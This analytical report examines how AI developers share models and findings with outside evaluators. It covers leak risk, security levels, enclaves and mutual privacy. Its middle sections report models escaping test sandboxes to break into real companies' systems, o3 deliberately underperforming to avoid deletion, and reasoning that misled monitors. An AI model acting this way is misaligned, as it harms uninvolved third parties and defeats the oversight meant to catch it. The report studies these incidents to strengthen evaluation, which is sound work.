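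Keeping the material longer raises the chance of a leak in the same way as adding recipients. If ten organisations each keep it for five years, the exponent becomes 50 and the chance of at least one leak rises to about 64%. A leak in the fifth year may matter less if the developer has fixed the weaknesses described in the report by then.

In practice, some recipients are more careful than others, and the careless ones can account for most of the risk. Suppose that nine recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is 14.0%. Removing the weakest recipient lowers it to 4.4%, while removing one of the careful ones lowers it only to 13.5%. A developer that wants to limit leaks may therefore gain more from checking its recipients' security than from reducing their number.

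The formula also leaves out the developer, which can leak the material too. If the developer has a 5% chance of a leak, sharing with five recipients at 2% each raises the total to 14.1%. The recipients add 9.1 percentage points, slightly less than the 9.6% chance they would create on their own. Recipients account for a smaller share of the total risk when the developer is less secure.

It is also unclear whether to count recipients by organisation or by person. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the authorised companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each of 2,000 people had a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the formula would put the chance of at least one leak that year at 86%. An evaluator that gives a report to three named analysts poses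 a very different risk from one that puts it on a shared drive, even though each counts as one organisation.

### When recipients share a supplier

The formula assumes that recipients fail independently, which is unlikely if they use the same software. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, links the Mercor breach to an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services and that developers typically download millions of times a day. A hacking group planted code in the library to steal login details. The code was found and removed within hours, but Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

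Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so a breach there could expose material from three rivals. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Evaluators may well use the same library, since they routinely connect software to several companies' models.

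File-transfer software creates a similar dependence. Nolan recalls that in 2023 a criminal gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a widely used transfer tool, and breached hundreds of organisations at once. If a developer's evaluators all received their confidential reports through the same tool, a single flaw could expose every copy.

Suppose ten recipients still have a 2% yearly chance of leaking each, but about half of that chance comes from a supplier they all use. The supplier has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that exposes all ten, and each recipient has a further chance of about 1% of leaking on its own. The chance of at least one leak falls from 18.3%, when leaks were independent, to 10.6%, because many of the failures now happen together. But the chance that all ten leak in the same year rises from practically zero to at least 1%.

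That result applies if each recipient's total risk stays at 2%. If the supplier's 1% comes on top of the original 2%, the chance of at least one leak rises to 19.1%. So a shared supplier can raise or lower the chance of at least one leak, depending on whether it adds a new weakness or replaces separate ones. In both cases, it makes all recipients leaking at once much more likely.

A failure that exposes several recipients at once does more damage if they hold different material. If all ten recipients have the same report, the first leak does most of the damage. But if one evaluator has the list of safeguard weaknesses and another has the transcripts, a shared failure could give an attacker both. A developer that splits up its findings so that no evaluator sees everything loses much of the benefit if the evaluators all store their parts with the same provider.

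A leak at one organisation can also make a leak at another more likely. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces a chain from LiteLLM to Mercor and from Mercor to Mythos. Some of the links are uncertain. Nolan reported that it was not clear how Lapsus$ had obtained Mercor's data, and the step from Mercor to Mythos depends on Bloomberg's anonymous source. The format of a web address would look harmless to almost anyone reviewing a document for release, but the group that accessed Mythos apparently used it to work out where to look. Hurel and colleagues warn more generally that attackers can use access rated low-risk to prepare for something more serious.

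### Why breach statistics don't supply p

A real number would be more useful than the illustrative 2%. The most prominent figures on outside suppliers come from Verizon's annual data breach report. Breaches involving a third party made up 48% of the total in the 2026 edition, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). The share was 30% in the previous edition (Expert Insights, *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents*, 2026) and 15% in the one before that (Security Management, *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025).

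These figures suggest that suppliers are a large and growing part of the problem, but they don't show how likely a given supplier is to leak. Verizon measures the share of breaches that involved a third party, but finding p would require the share of third parties that had a breach.

The share of breaches that involve a third party can be very different from the chance that a given supplier relationship leads to a breach. If there were 1,000 breaches in a year and 480 involved a third party, Verizon's share would be 48%. If the companies that Verizon's contributors cover had 50,000 supplier relationships in total, about 1% of those relationships would have led to a breach. With 500,000 relationships, the rate would be about 0.1%, and the share would still be 48%. The widely quoted 60% increase is the rise in the share from 30% to 48%, and doesn't mean that any one supplier became 60% more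 likely to fail.

These breaches are also a poor guide to how evaluation results might leak. In the theft of Drift's access tokens, which Expert Insights gives as a textbook case of third-party involvement, attackers used a software connection to reach customer records. An evaluator with a confidential report on a few laptops has fewer customers whose data a criminal could sell, but it might interest a foreign intelligence service more than most companies would. Verizon also collects its data from organisations such as law enforcement agencies and incident response firms, which mostly see breaches that somebody noticed and reported.

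Estimating p for evaluators would require knowing how many hold confidential findings, how long they keep them, and how many have leaked. Hurel and colleagues want the field to collect such data as more evaluations take place under formal access agreements, so that evidence can gradually replace expert judgement in their matrix. A precise figure would take a long time to produce because the field is so small. Even if 30 evaluators went three years without a leak, that record would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with each having a yearly chance of leaking as high as 3.3%.

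## How does weak security at evaluators limit their access, and what does that cost?

Nobody has measured how often evaluators leak, so a developer has to judge each evaluator's security before deciding what to share. It needs to know whether the evaluator can keep findings, transcripts and passwords confidential and, for hacking tests, whether it can contain the model, because a model that reaches real computers can do real damage. The security risks Charnock and colleagues discuss are mostly about confidentiality, but the failures that became public in 2026 were failures of containment.

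### How secure does an evaluator need to be?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for a model's weights according to the attackers each level should probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading hacking institutions, such as major intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable of these institutions.

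A small nonprofit could plausibly reach SL2 with well-managed laptops, physical login keys and prompt software updates. SL3 is much harder because the defences have to work against the nonprofit's own staff. In a team of 15, the person who manages the accounts may also run the tests, and separating those jobs means hiring someone. Even a large technology company would struggle to reach SL4 or SL5.

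An evaluator that works through an API doesn't need to meet the higher levels, though, because it never holds the weights. A thief who broke into its network would find login details and transcripts, and how much protection those need depends on what they contain. The case for RAND's higher levels is stronger when an evaluator has white-box access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator that can see activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of a model's internal values, possibly including its weights.

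### What the European code promises evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI ties evaluators' access to security. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, summarises the terms in a comparison of eight developers. Developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the model has already proved comparably safe or the developer can't appoint an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

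The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. In return, the developer gives them adequate access, information, time and resources, such as computing power and engineering support. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without express permission.

The institute's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) places a similar list in the part of the code about developers' in-house teams. If the list applies only to those teams, a developer could offer outsiders less and still comply.

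The table shows the deepest access and longest test period that five developers gave outside evaluators for models released in 2025. Much of the data comes from the companies' own answers to the institute's survey. Anthropic's test period comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Deepest access | Longest test period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release version through an API | A week or less |
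| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version without filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only version without filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version without filters | Not stated |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Every entry in the table counts as black-box access. Under the code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Of these developers, only xAI clearly allowed that long.

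### The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all learned that their models had broken into real computer systems during cyber tests run by Irregular. The discoveries came after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July, in which several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. After that disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records.

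Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins at three organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four of the runs, the model was told to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

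The other cases were similar. OpenAI reported in a post of 4 August, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta confirmed an incident to Fortune (2026) and said, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service.

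Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, but Google did not confirm its case until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

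Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the environment had internet access by mistake and traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. All three involved an open internet connection, so fixing one scenario would not have been enough.

Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or that their data leaked. The known harm from the weak containment was to third parties rather than to the developers who had shared their models. At one outside company, Claude took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real records.

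Irregular says the break-ins happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. But it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If an evaluation had 3,000 runs, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one would be about 26%.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem in July. It had given models internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI's post, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. ComplexDiscovery reported that the institute found no real-world harm from these events and that no model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran.

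The institute detected the activity much faster than Irregular or Anthropic had. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation started, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. Irregular explains that its logs are full of attacks the models are supposed to make, so ordinary monitoring software flags most of them. The institute was also running hacking tests, so its faster detection suggests that it may be easier to spot data leaving the environment than to spot an attack inside it that the model wasn't supposed to make.

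Anthropic accepts part of the blame, saying that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward.

### How the developers responded

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, and by 31 August it had let outside evaluators resume too. External cyber tests of its unreleased models therefore stopped for at most 39 days.

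Before resuming, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the evaluator runs the model in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, keeps the API keys outside the sandbox, and verifies the set-up before each evaluation. It also has the model try to escape under close human supervision. It confirms that each task has a solution, because models facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. Each prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope, and a monitor ends any run that goes beyond them.

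These practices are almost entirely about containment, though keeping the API keys out of the sandbox also helps with confidentiality. An evaluator could follow every practice and still leave a report on an open shared drive, because none of them covers who may read the transcripts or how long the evaluator may keep them.

The practices also take time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, and in Anthropic's four incidents a single run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic would ideally like evaluators to test their sandboxes at length before they begin, which would use up much of a 72-hour window. Tight deadlines may have contributed to the original mistakes by leaving evaluators less time to check their connections. A developer that wants better security from evaluators may have to give them more time with the model.

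Isolation can also make a test less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so scenarios without it lose some of their value. Morris adds in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that restricting a model's tools may hide abilities researchers need to find before release. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access for particular tests if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.

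Irregular had already paused the affected tests, and OpenAI did not announce a general halt in its August post. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, handles credentials, sets conditions for stopping a test, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Evaluators could lose access if that review makes such requests harder to approve, though OpenAI also said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent testing.

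In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Anthropic's response gave METR more access than before. The two signed an agreement for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

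### What do restricted tests miss?

The argument for deeper access predates these incidents. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box methods were unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones it chooses.

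More recent work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to OpenAI's o3 model. A hidden note said that developers would delete any model that scored well. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score.

O'Brien notes that much of what researchers know about this kind of deliberate underperformance comes from reading models' chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, so evaluators can learn a good deal without seeing a model's internals. But chains of thought may be getting less informative. In the UK institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions,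 down from 11%.

Apollo Research got its most direct evidence from another experiment with o3, in which it edited the model's reasoning. Removing passages about possibly being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator that tested the unedited model would therefore have underestimated how often it took covert actions.

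Underestimating how often a behaviour occurs matters more when the behaviour is rare, because a test will catch a common one anyway. Suppose a model acts deceptively in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 0.18% when it doesn't, about the same ratio as in the first o3 comparison. In 500 independent runs, an evaluator would have about a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model suspected a test, and about a 59% chance if it didn't.

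Apollo Research cites this experiment in its case for white-box access, but the experiment only required editing the model's reasoning, which a developer could allow without sharing the model's activations or gradients. The evidence for looking inside a model comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, where staff found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in the model's internals at a rate of 6.5%. The model stated such awareness at a rate of 0.8%.

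Those results show that the methods can reveal things that reading the reasoning would miss, but not how much more an outside evaluator would find by repeating the work after Anthropic's staff had done it. Apollo Research also has an interest in the outcome, since it would be one of the evaluators to get deeper access.

Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins gives a more mixed picture of white-box methods. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning misled them. This supports Apollo Research's view that the chain of thought isn't enough. But examining the model's internals gave only weak evidence about whether its statements matched its internal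 state.

Anthropic learned more by rerunning the model from chosen points with altered evidence about whether its environment was real. Stronger evidence that it was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until that evidence was unambiguous. An outside evaluator could do much of this work with the transcripts and an interface for editing them and continuing the run. So evaluators might get a good part of the benefit of deeper access with far less than full white-box access.

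Lack of time also limits what evaluators can find. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build tailored software for them or rerun the ones that failed, so they are likely to find only obvious problems. O'Brien also complains that evaluators lack time and access, but relies on Charnock and colleagues for the details, so this isn't independent confirmation. Longer tests have a drawback too, because a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation, and the evaluator may test a version that the developer never releases.

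### An assurance in place of results

When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not share those results in full. The assurance was useful because a false one would have been risky for OpenAI, since later evidence could expose it. The assurance also revealed almost nothing that could leak.

But METR might learn very little from the assurance, even if it were true. OpenAI could honestly report finding no contradiction if it had never run a test capable of contradicting METR's findings. METR would need to know which tests OpenAI had run, and how thoroughly, to judge whether they supported its findings or had missed the same things its own work had missed.

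OpenAI has shared much more when it wanted outsiders to check its work. In the outside review of gpt-oss, it spent several weeks sharing its test records and the details of how it had fine-tuned the model to bring out dangerous abilities. Instructions for making a model more dangerous are among the more sensitive things a developer could share, especially when anyone can download the model. OpenAI's decision to share them makes it harder to argue that security rules out sharing internal results in general.

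### When is deeper access worth the risk of a leak?

Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of models have a hidden dangerous capability, and that deeper access raises an evaluator's chance of finding it from 50% to 80%. Of the five such models in every 100, the evaluator would miss 2.5 on average with restricted access and one with deeper access, so deeper access would prevent 1.5 misses.

Suppose also that deeper access adds a 2% chance of a leak for each model, or two leaks per 100 models on average. Deeper access is worth it if preventing 1.5 misses avoids more harm than two leaks cause, which is the case when a leak does less than 75% as much harm as a miss.

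Let *p* be the share of models that hide a dangerous capability. Suppose deeper access raises the chance of detecting that capability by *g* and the chance of a leak by *q*. Deeper access is worthwhile if the harm of a leak, divided by the harm of a miss, is less than *pg*/*q*. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Misses prevented per 100 models | Break-even harm of a leak, relative to a miss |
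|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1% of models hide a capability | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 20% of models hide a capability | 6 | 3 |
| Detection rises only to 60% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Added leak chance is 0.5% | 1.5 | 3 |

If better security at an evaluator cuts the added chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%, the break-even point shifts as much as it would if the share of dangerous models rose from 5% to 20%. Evaluators can improve their security without knowing how common hidden capabilities are.

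The calculation assumes that the developer acts on what the evaluator finds. If the developer ignores a third of the warnings, deeper access prevents only one miss per 100 models, and the break-even point falls to 0.5. The calculation also treats all leaks as equally harmful. A leaked password that the developer cancels within an hour might do far less harm than a miss, while a leaked method for making a pathogen could do more, because nobody can take it back.

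A second evaluator adds less than the first. If one evaluator with deep access finds 80% of dangerous capabilities, a second, independent evaluator with the same detection rate would find 80% of the rest. It would prevent 0.8 misses per 100 models while adding about the same chance of a leak as the first, which puts the break-even point at about 0.4. In practice, the two would tend to miss the same things, so the second would probably prevent fewer misses than that. This favours giving deep access to a few evaluators with different methods.

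Containment failures are hard to include in this calculation. A developer that accepts the risk of a leak is partly risking its own secrets, but the companies whose systems Claude and Gemini entered had not agreed to the risk.

### Is security sometimes a pretext?

Developers have reasons besides security to restrict evaluators, including the wish to avoid bad news before a release, and some of their choices are hard to explain by security alone. OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator a version of GPT-5 without filters or trained refusals, which would be very useful to an attacker. METR received an assurance about OpenAI's internal results. It would have learned much more from sample sizes and confidence intervals, which would have been of little use to an attacker.

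There may be an innocent explanation, since a developer can cancel a login but can't take back what an evaluator has learned from a document. Preparing internal results for outsiders also takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate obstacle from security. A developer in the last weeks before a release may have nobody free to do it.

Anthropic's halt in July doesn't look like a pretext for avoiding scrutiny, since it followed real break-ins, applied to Anthropic's own tests as well, and ended within six weeks. Developers also often commission outside tests that no law requires, and one that wanted no scrutiny could skip them. But such a developer might still commission a shallow test, which may bring it more credit than no test and carry little risk of an awkward result.

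Apollo Research proposes a rule that would make it harder for developers to use security as a pretext for denying access. If a developer's own staff used a kind of access in their evaluations, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. As written, the rule makes no exception for insecure evaluators, although poor security is sometimes a good reason to refuse. In such cases, the developer could state which protections are missing, and the evaluator could try to add them. If the developer still refused after the evaluator added them, security would no longer explain the refusal.

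### Who could meet strict requirements?

Stricter security requirements would favour large evaluators. A hardened sandbox, constant monitoring and staff to review the alerts cost roughly the same whether an organisation runs two evaluations a year or 20, so a small nonprofit pays more per evaluation. If it stops doing evaluations, the field loses its methods and perhaps some independence, since the remaining evaluators may depend more on developers' fees.

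Money doesn't guarantee security either. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, at a reported valuation of $450 million, yet its environment had an open internet connection that nobody noticed for months. Irregular would have met a requirement based on an evaluator's size or budget. Checking the network connections before each test might have caught the mistake, and a small organisation could do that too.

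Strict security requirements could also weaken the European code. The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, and fewer evaluators will qualify as the developer's security requirements get stricter. At the extreme, a developer could set a standard that no independent evaluator meets, then cite the shortage as its reason for testing alone. Whoever enforces the code would have to decide whether a developer's efforts are reasonable when its own requirements have caused the shortage.

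Developers could help small evaluators meet the requirements, as the code's promise of engineering support suggests. For example, a developer could provide a ready-made sandbox. The evaluator would need to inspect it independently, because a fault could affect every evaluator that used the sandbox.

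## Which controls let evaluators see more at less risk?

Evaluators can lower the chance of a leak by improving their security. Arranging the work so that they never hold the most sensitive material also helps. This is easier with models than with reports, because a developer can let someone use a model without giving them a copy, but anyone who reads a report learns what is in it.

### Keeping the weights in place

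Under structured access, the evaluator's software sends each request to the developer's server along with a key. The server checks what the key allows, runs the model, and returns only the agreed kinds of output, such as text alone or text with probabilities. Hurel and colleagues recommend tailoring the interface to the evaluation, so a key for testing a biology filter might not allow fine-tuning.

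The weights stay on the developer's servers, so a burglar or a dishonest employee at the evaluator can't copy them. But a stolen access key still works until someone cancels it. Anyone who can send enough prompts can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The developer also receives every question the evaluator asks.

The developer can also limit how much data leaves its servers each day. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy the weights out, and by then the model would probably be out of date. But a page describing a weakness in the model's safeguards takes up about 3,000 bytes, which could be sent out in a quarter of a second at the same average rate. The table shows the effect of stricter limits.

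| Daily limit | Time to remove the weights | Pages of text that fit in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | About 333,000 |
| 1 megabyte | About 2,700 years | About 333 |
| 3 kilobytes | About 900,000 years | 1 |

Output limits protect model weights far better than findings. Even under the strictest limit, which would let the evaluator read only one page of the model's answers a day, the description of the weakness would leak on the first day.

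Even for weights, the limit has to apply to all traffic combined. If ten accounts each had a gigabyte limit, copying out the weights would take 100 days instead of 1,000, or 50 if the weights were also compressed to half a byte each. The limit also does little to prevent distillation, since a gigabyte holds well over 100 million words of answers.

### Confidential computing, step by step

With structured access, the evaluator has to trust the developer's servers with its questions. If the model ran on the evaluator's computers instead, the developer would have to trust those computers with the model's weights. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, describes two ways around this. One uses a neutral third party that both sides trust to run the test. The other uses confidential computing, where software runs in a hardware-protected area, called a secure enclave, whose contents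 the machine's operator can't read.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations can use an enclave to run a test together:

1. The chip's maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
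2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes.
3. The developer and the evaluator each compare the report with the fingerprints of the software they agreed to run, a check known as attestation. If the source code is public, either of them can rebuild the software and work out the correct fingerprints independently.
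4. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test questions, both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The chip keeps the enclave's memory encrypted with a temporary key, so an engineer who inspected the machine would see only scrambled data.
5. Both parties approve the code for the test. The enclave runs it and releases the approved results to the recipients they chose.
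6. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key.

AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that encrypts the links between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same machine.

An enclave prevents leaks through the cloud company's staff or a stolen disk. It also lets the developer and the evaluator combine their secrets without revealing them to each other. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip's maker would have to collude to break the protection. That holds only if the chip's secrets stay secret and the software has no serious flaws.

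Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to establish that the software is safe. If both parties approve a program that copies the questions to an outside server, the questions will leak even though the attestation report is valid. An enclave can also release hazardous findings while working as approved, such as a transcript containing a working method for defeating a safeguard.

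*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that fine-tuning needs protection equivalent to what the model has while answering prompts. An evaluator that wants to train a model further on its own examples would therefore need an enclave that covers the training too.

### Measurements from inside the model

A strict output limit hinders evaluators who want to study a model's internals. A full set of gradients for one example includes a number for every weight, so at one byte per number, exporting it from the trillion-weight model would take as long as exporting the weights themselves. Activations are smaller but still large. If a model computed 10,000 two-byte values in each of 100 layers, each token of text would produce 2 megabytes of activations, and a limit of one gigabyte a day would cover only 500 tokens, about a page of ordinary prose or less.

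The evaluator could instead do the analysis next to the model and take away a summary. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), develops this idea into a three-part architecture. The first part is confidential computing. The paper proposes building an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" on top of it, a standard way to get analytical signals from inside the model without seeing its raw weights. The third part is a controlled exit for data, which limits how much of the model anyone could extract.

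An evaluator might want to know how often a model internally represents that it is in a test. With this kind of interface, the evaluator could run 5,000 prompts and ask for the percentage in which a particular internal signal passed a threshold. Only that percentage would leave the enclave, instead of the activations from all 5,000 prompts.

This architecture is a proposal, and according to the paper its interface still needs to be built and tested. The paper analyses the threats to the architecture and sets out three ways to distribute trust among the parties. It describes the underlying confidential computing as ready for production use and suggests a pilot facility as the next step.

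Some early evidence on speed comes from a report by Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, on similar work for the think tank Pour Demain. The code that hooked into the model's internals accounted for at most a few percentage points of the slowdown. Running the model in a less optimised mode accounted for more. Tinfoil concluded that even a simple implementation worked well enough, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Good speed also wouldn't show that the exit controls could stop a determined attacker.

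Several summaries that each look harmless might reveal a secret when someone combines them. Differential privacy, one of the controls Hurel and colleagues list, adds random noise to results, which makes the underlying data harder to reconstruct. The noise also makes the evaluator's measurements less precise. An error of one percentage point would hardly affect a comparison between 13% and 24%, but it would hide a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs.

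Enclaves are also awkward for exploratory work, in which evaluators choose each test based on earlier results. *INTCC* (2026), a proposal for more flexible enclaves, argues that enclaves' rigid security model is incompatible with interactive use. It cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium that unrestricted debugging tools make it almost impossible to guarantee confidentiality. Anthropic learned the most about Mythos 5's break-in by rerunning the model from chosen points with altered evidence, which an evaluator limited to a fixed set of measurements might not be able to do.

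The developer could let evaluators request measurements that aren't on the menu. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a similar procedure in agreements with evaluators who work inside a company, because overly restrictive terms could stop them from following up unexpected findings. But someone has to review every request, and if that person works for the developer, the developer can turn down the awkward ones.

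### The evaluator's test questions

Most work on secure access has focused on protecting developers. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluators need protection too, and that current methods rarely provide it.

They define the problem using sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

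P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator might need activations that the developer regards as a trade secret, while the developer might want to see the test questions in case a bad result comes from a badly worded one. Giving the evaluator deeper access would provide the activations, but the developer still couldn't check the questions.

An evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one the public will use, because a developer could swap versions between the test and the release. But the developer may not want to describe how the versions differ. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would distinguish it from the others without revealing anything about it. The evaluator would also need a way to check that the identifier was accurate.

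Evaluators seek guarantees that developers won't log their prompts, mainly because logged questions could end up in training data, even by accident. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be hazardous in themselves. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and the fully private set stayed off OpenAI's servers.

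It is unclear how often this kind of contamination happens. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested. But that study used public benchmarks, which can enter training data from the internet, so it doesn't show that developers train on evaluators' private prompts.

A contract is the usual protection. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate a computer's screen, keeps a set of questions private and releases only aggregate scores on them. It forbids using these questions unless the model's operator guarantees that it won't train on them, inspect them by hand, or keep them beyond the temporary logs it needs to run the service.

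In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that contracts and no-logging procedures have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. They may be right, but an enclave gives the evaluator something to check, which matters because an evaluator can't tell from outside whether an engineer forgot to turn off a log.

Not logging evaluators' prompts has a security drawback. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, which could reveal an attempt to distil the model. A developer that keeps no record of the prompts can't review them later. Anthropic also needed its old test records to find its models' break-ins.

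The evaluator could keep the logs instead and hand over the relevant parts after an incident. The developer would then depend on the evaluator's monitoring, and Irregular's monitoring had missed the break-ins. An automated monitor inside an enclave might be a better compromise if it could stop a suspicious run without showing the prompts to anyone. Both parties would have to approve the monitor's code, and the evaluator might still need to explain some false alarms.

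### Two trials of secure enclaves

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small trial. The trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions.

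The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the work. At that pace, 20 follow-up tests would take about nine hours of calls, though people would presumably get faster with practice.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents this trial as a successful demonstration that a government body and an AI company can jointly control evaluations of frontier models. The trial did demonstrate a procedure, but neither side had secrets at stake, so neither had much reason to refuse. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the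 trial didn't protect either organisation's confidential material.

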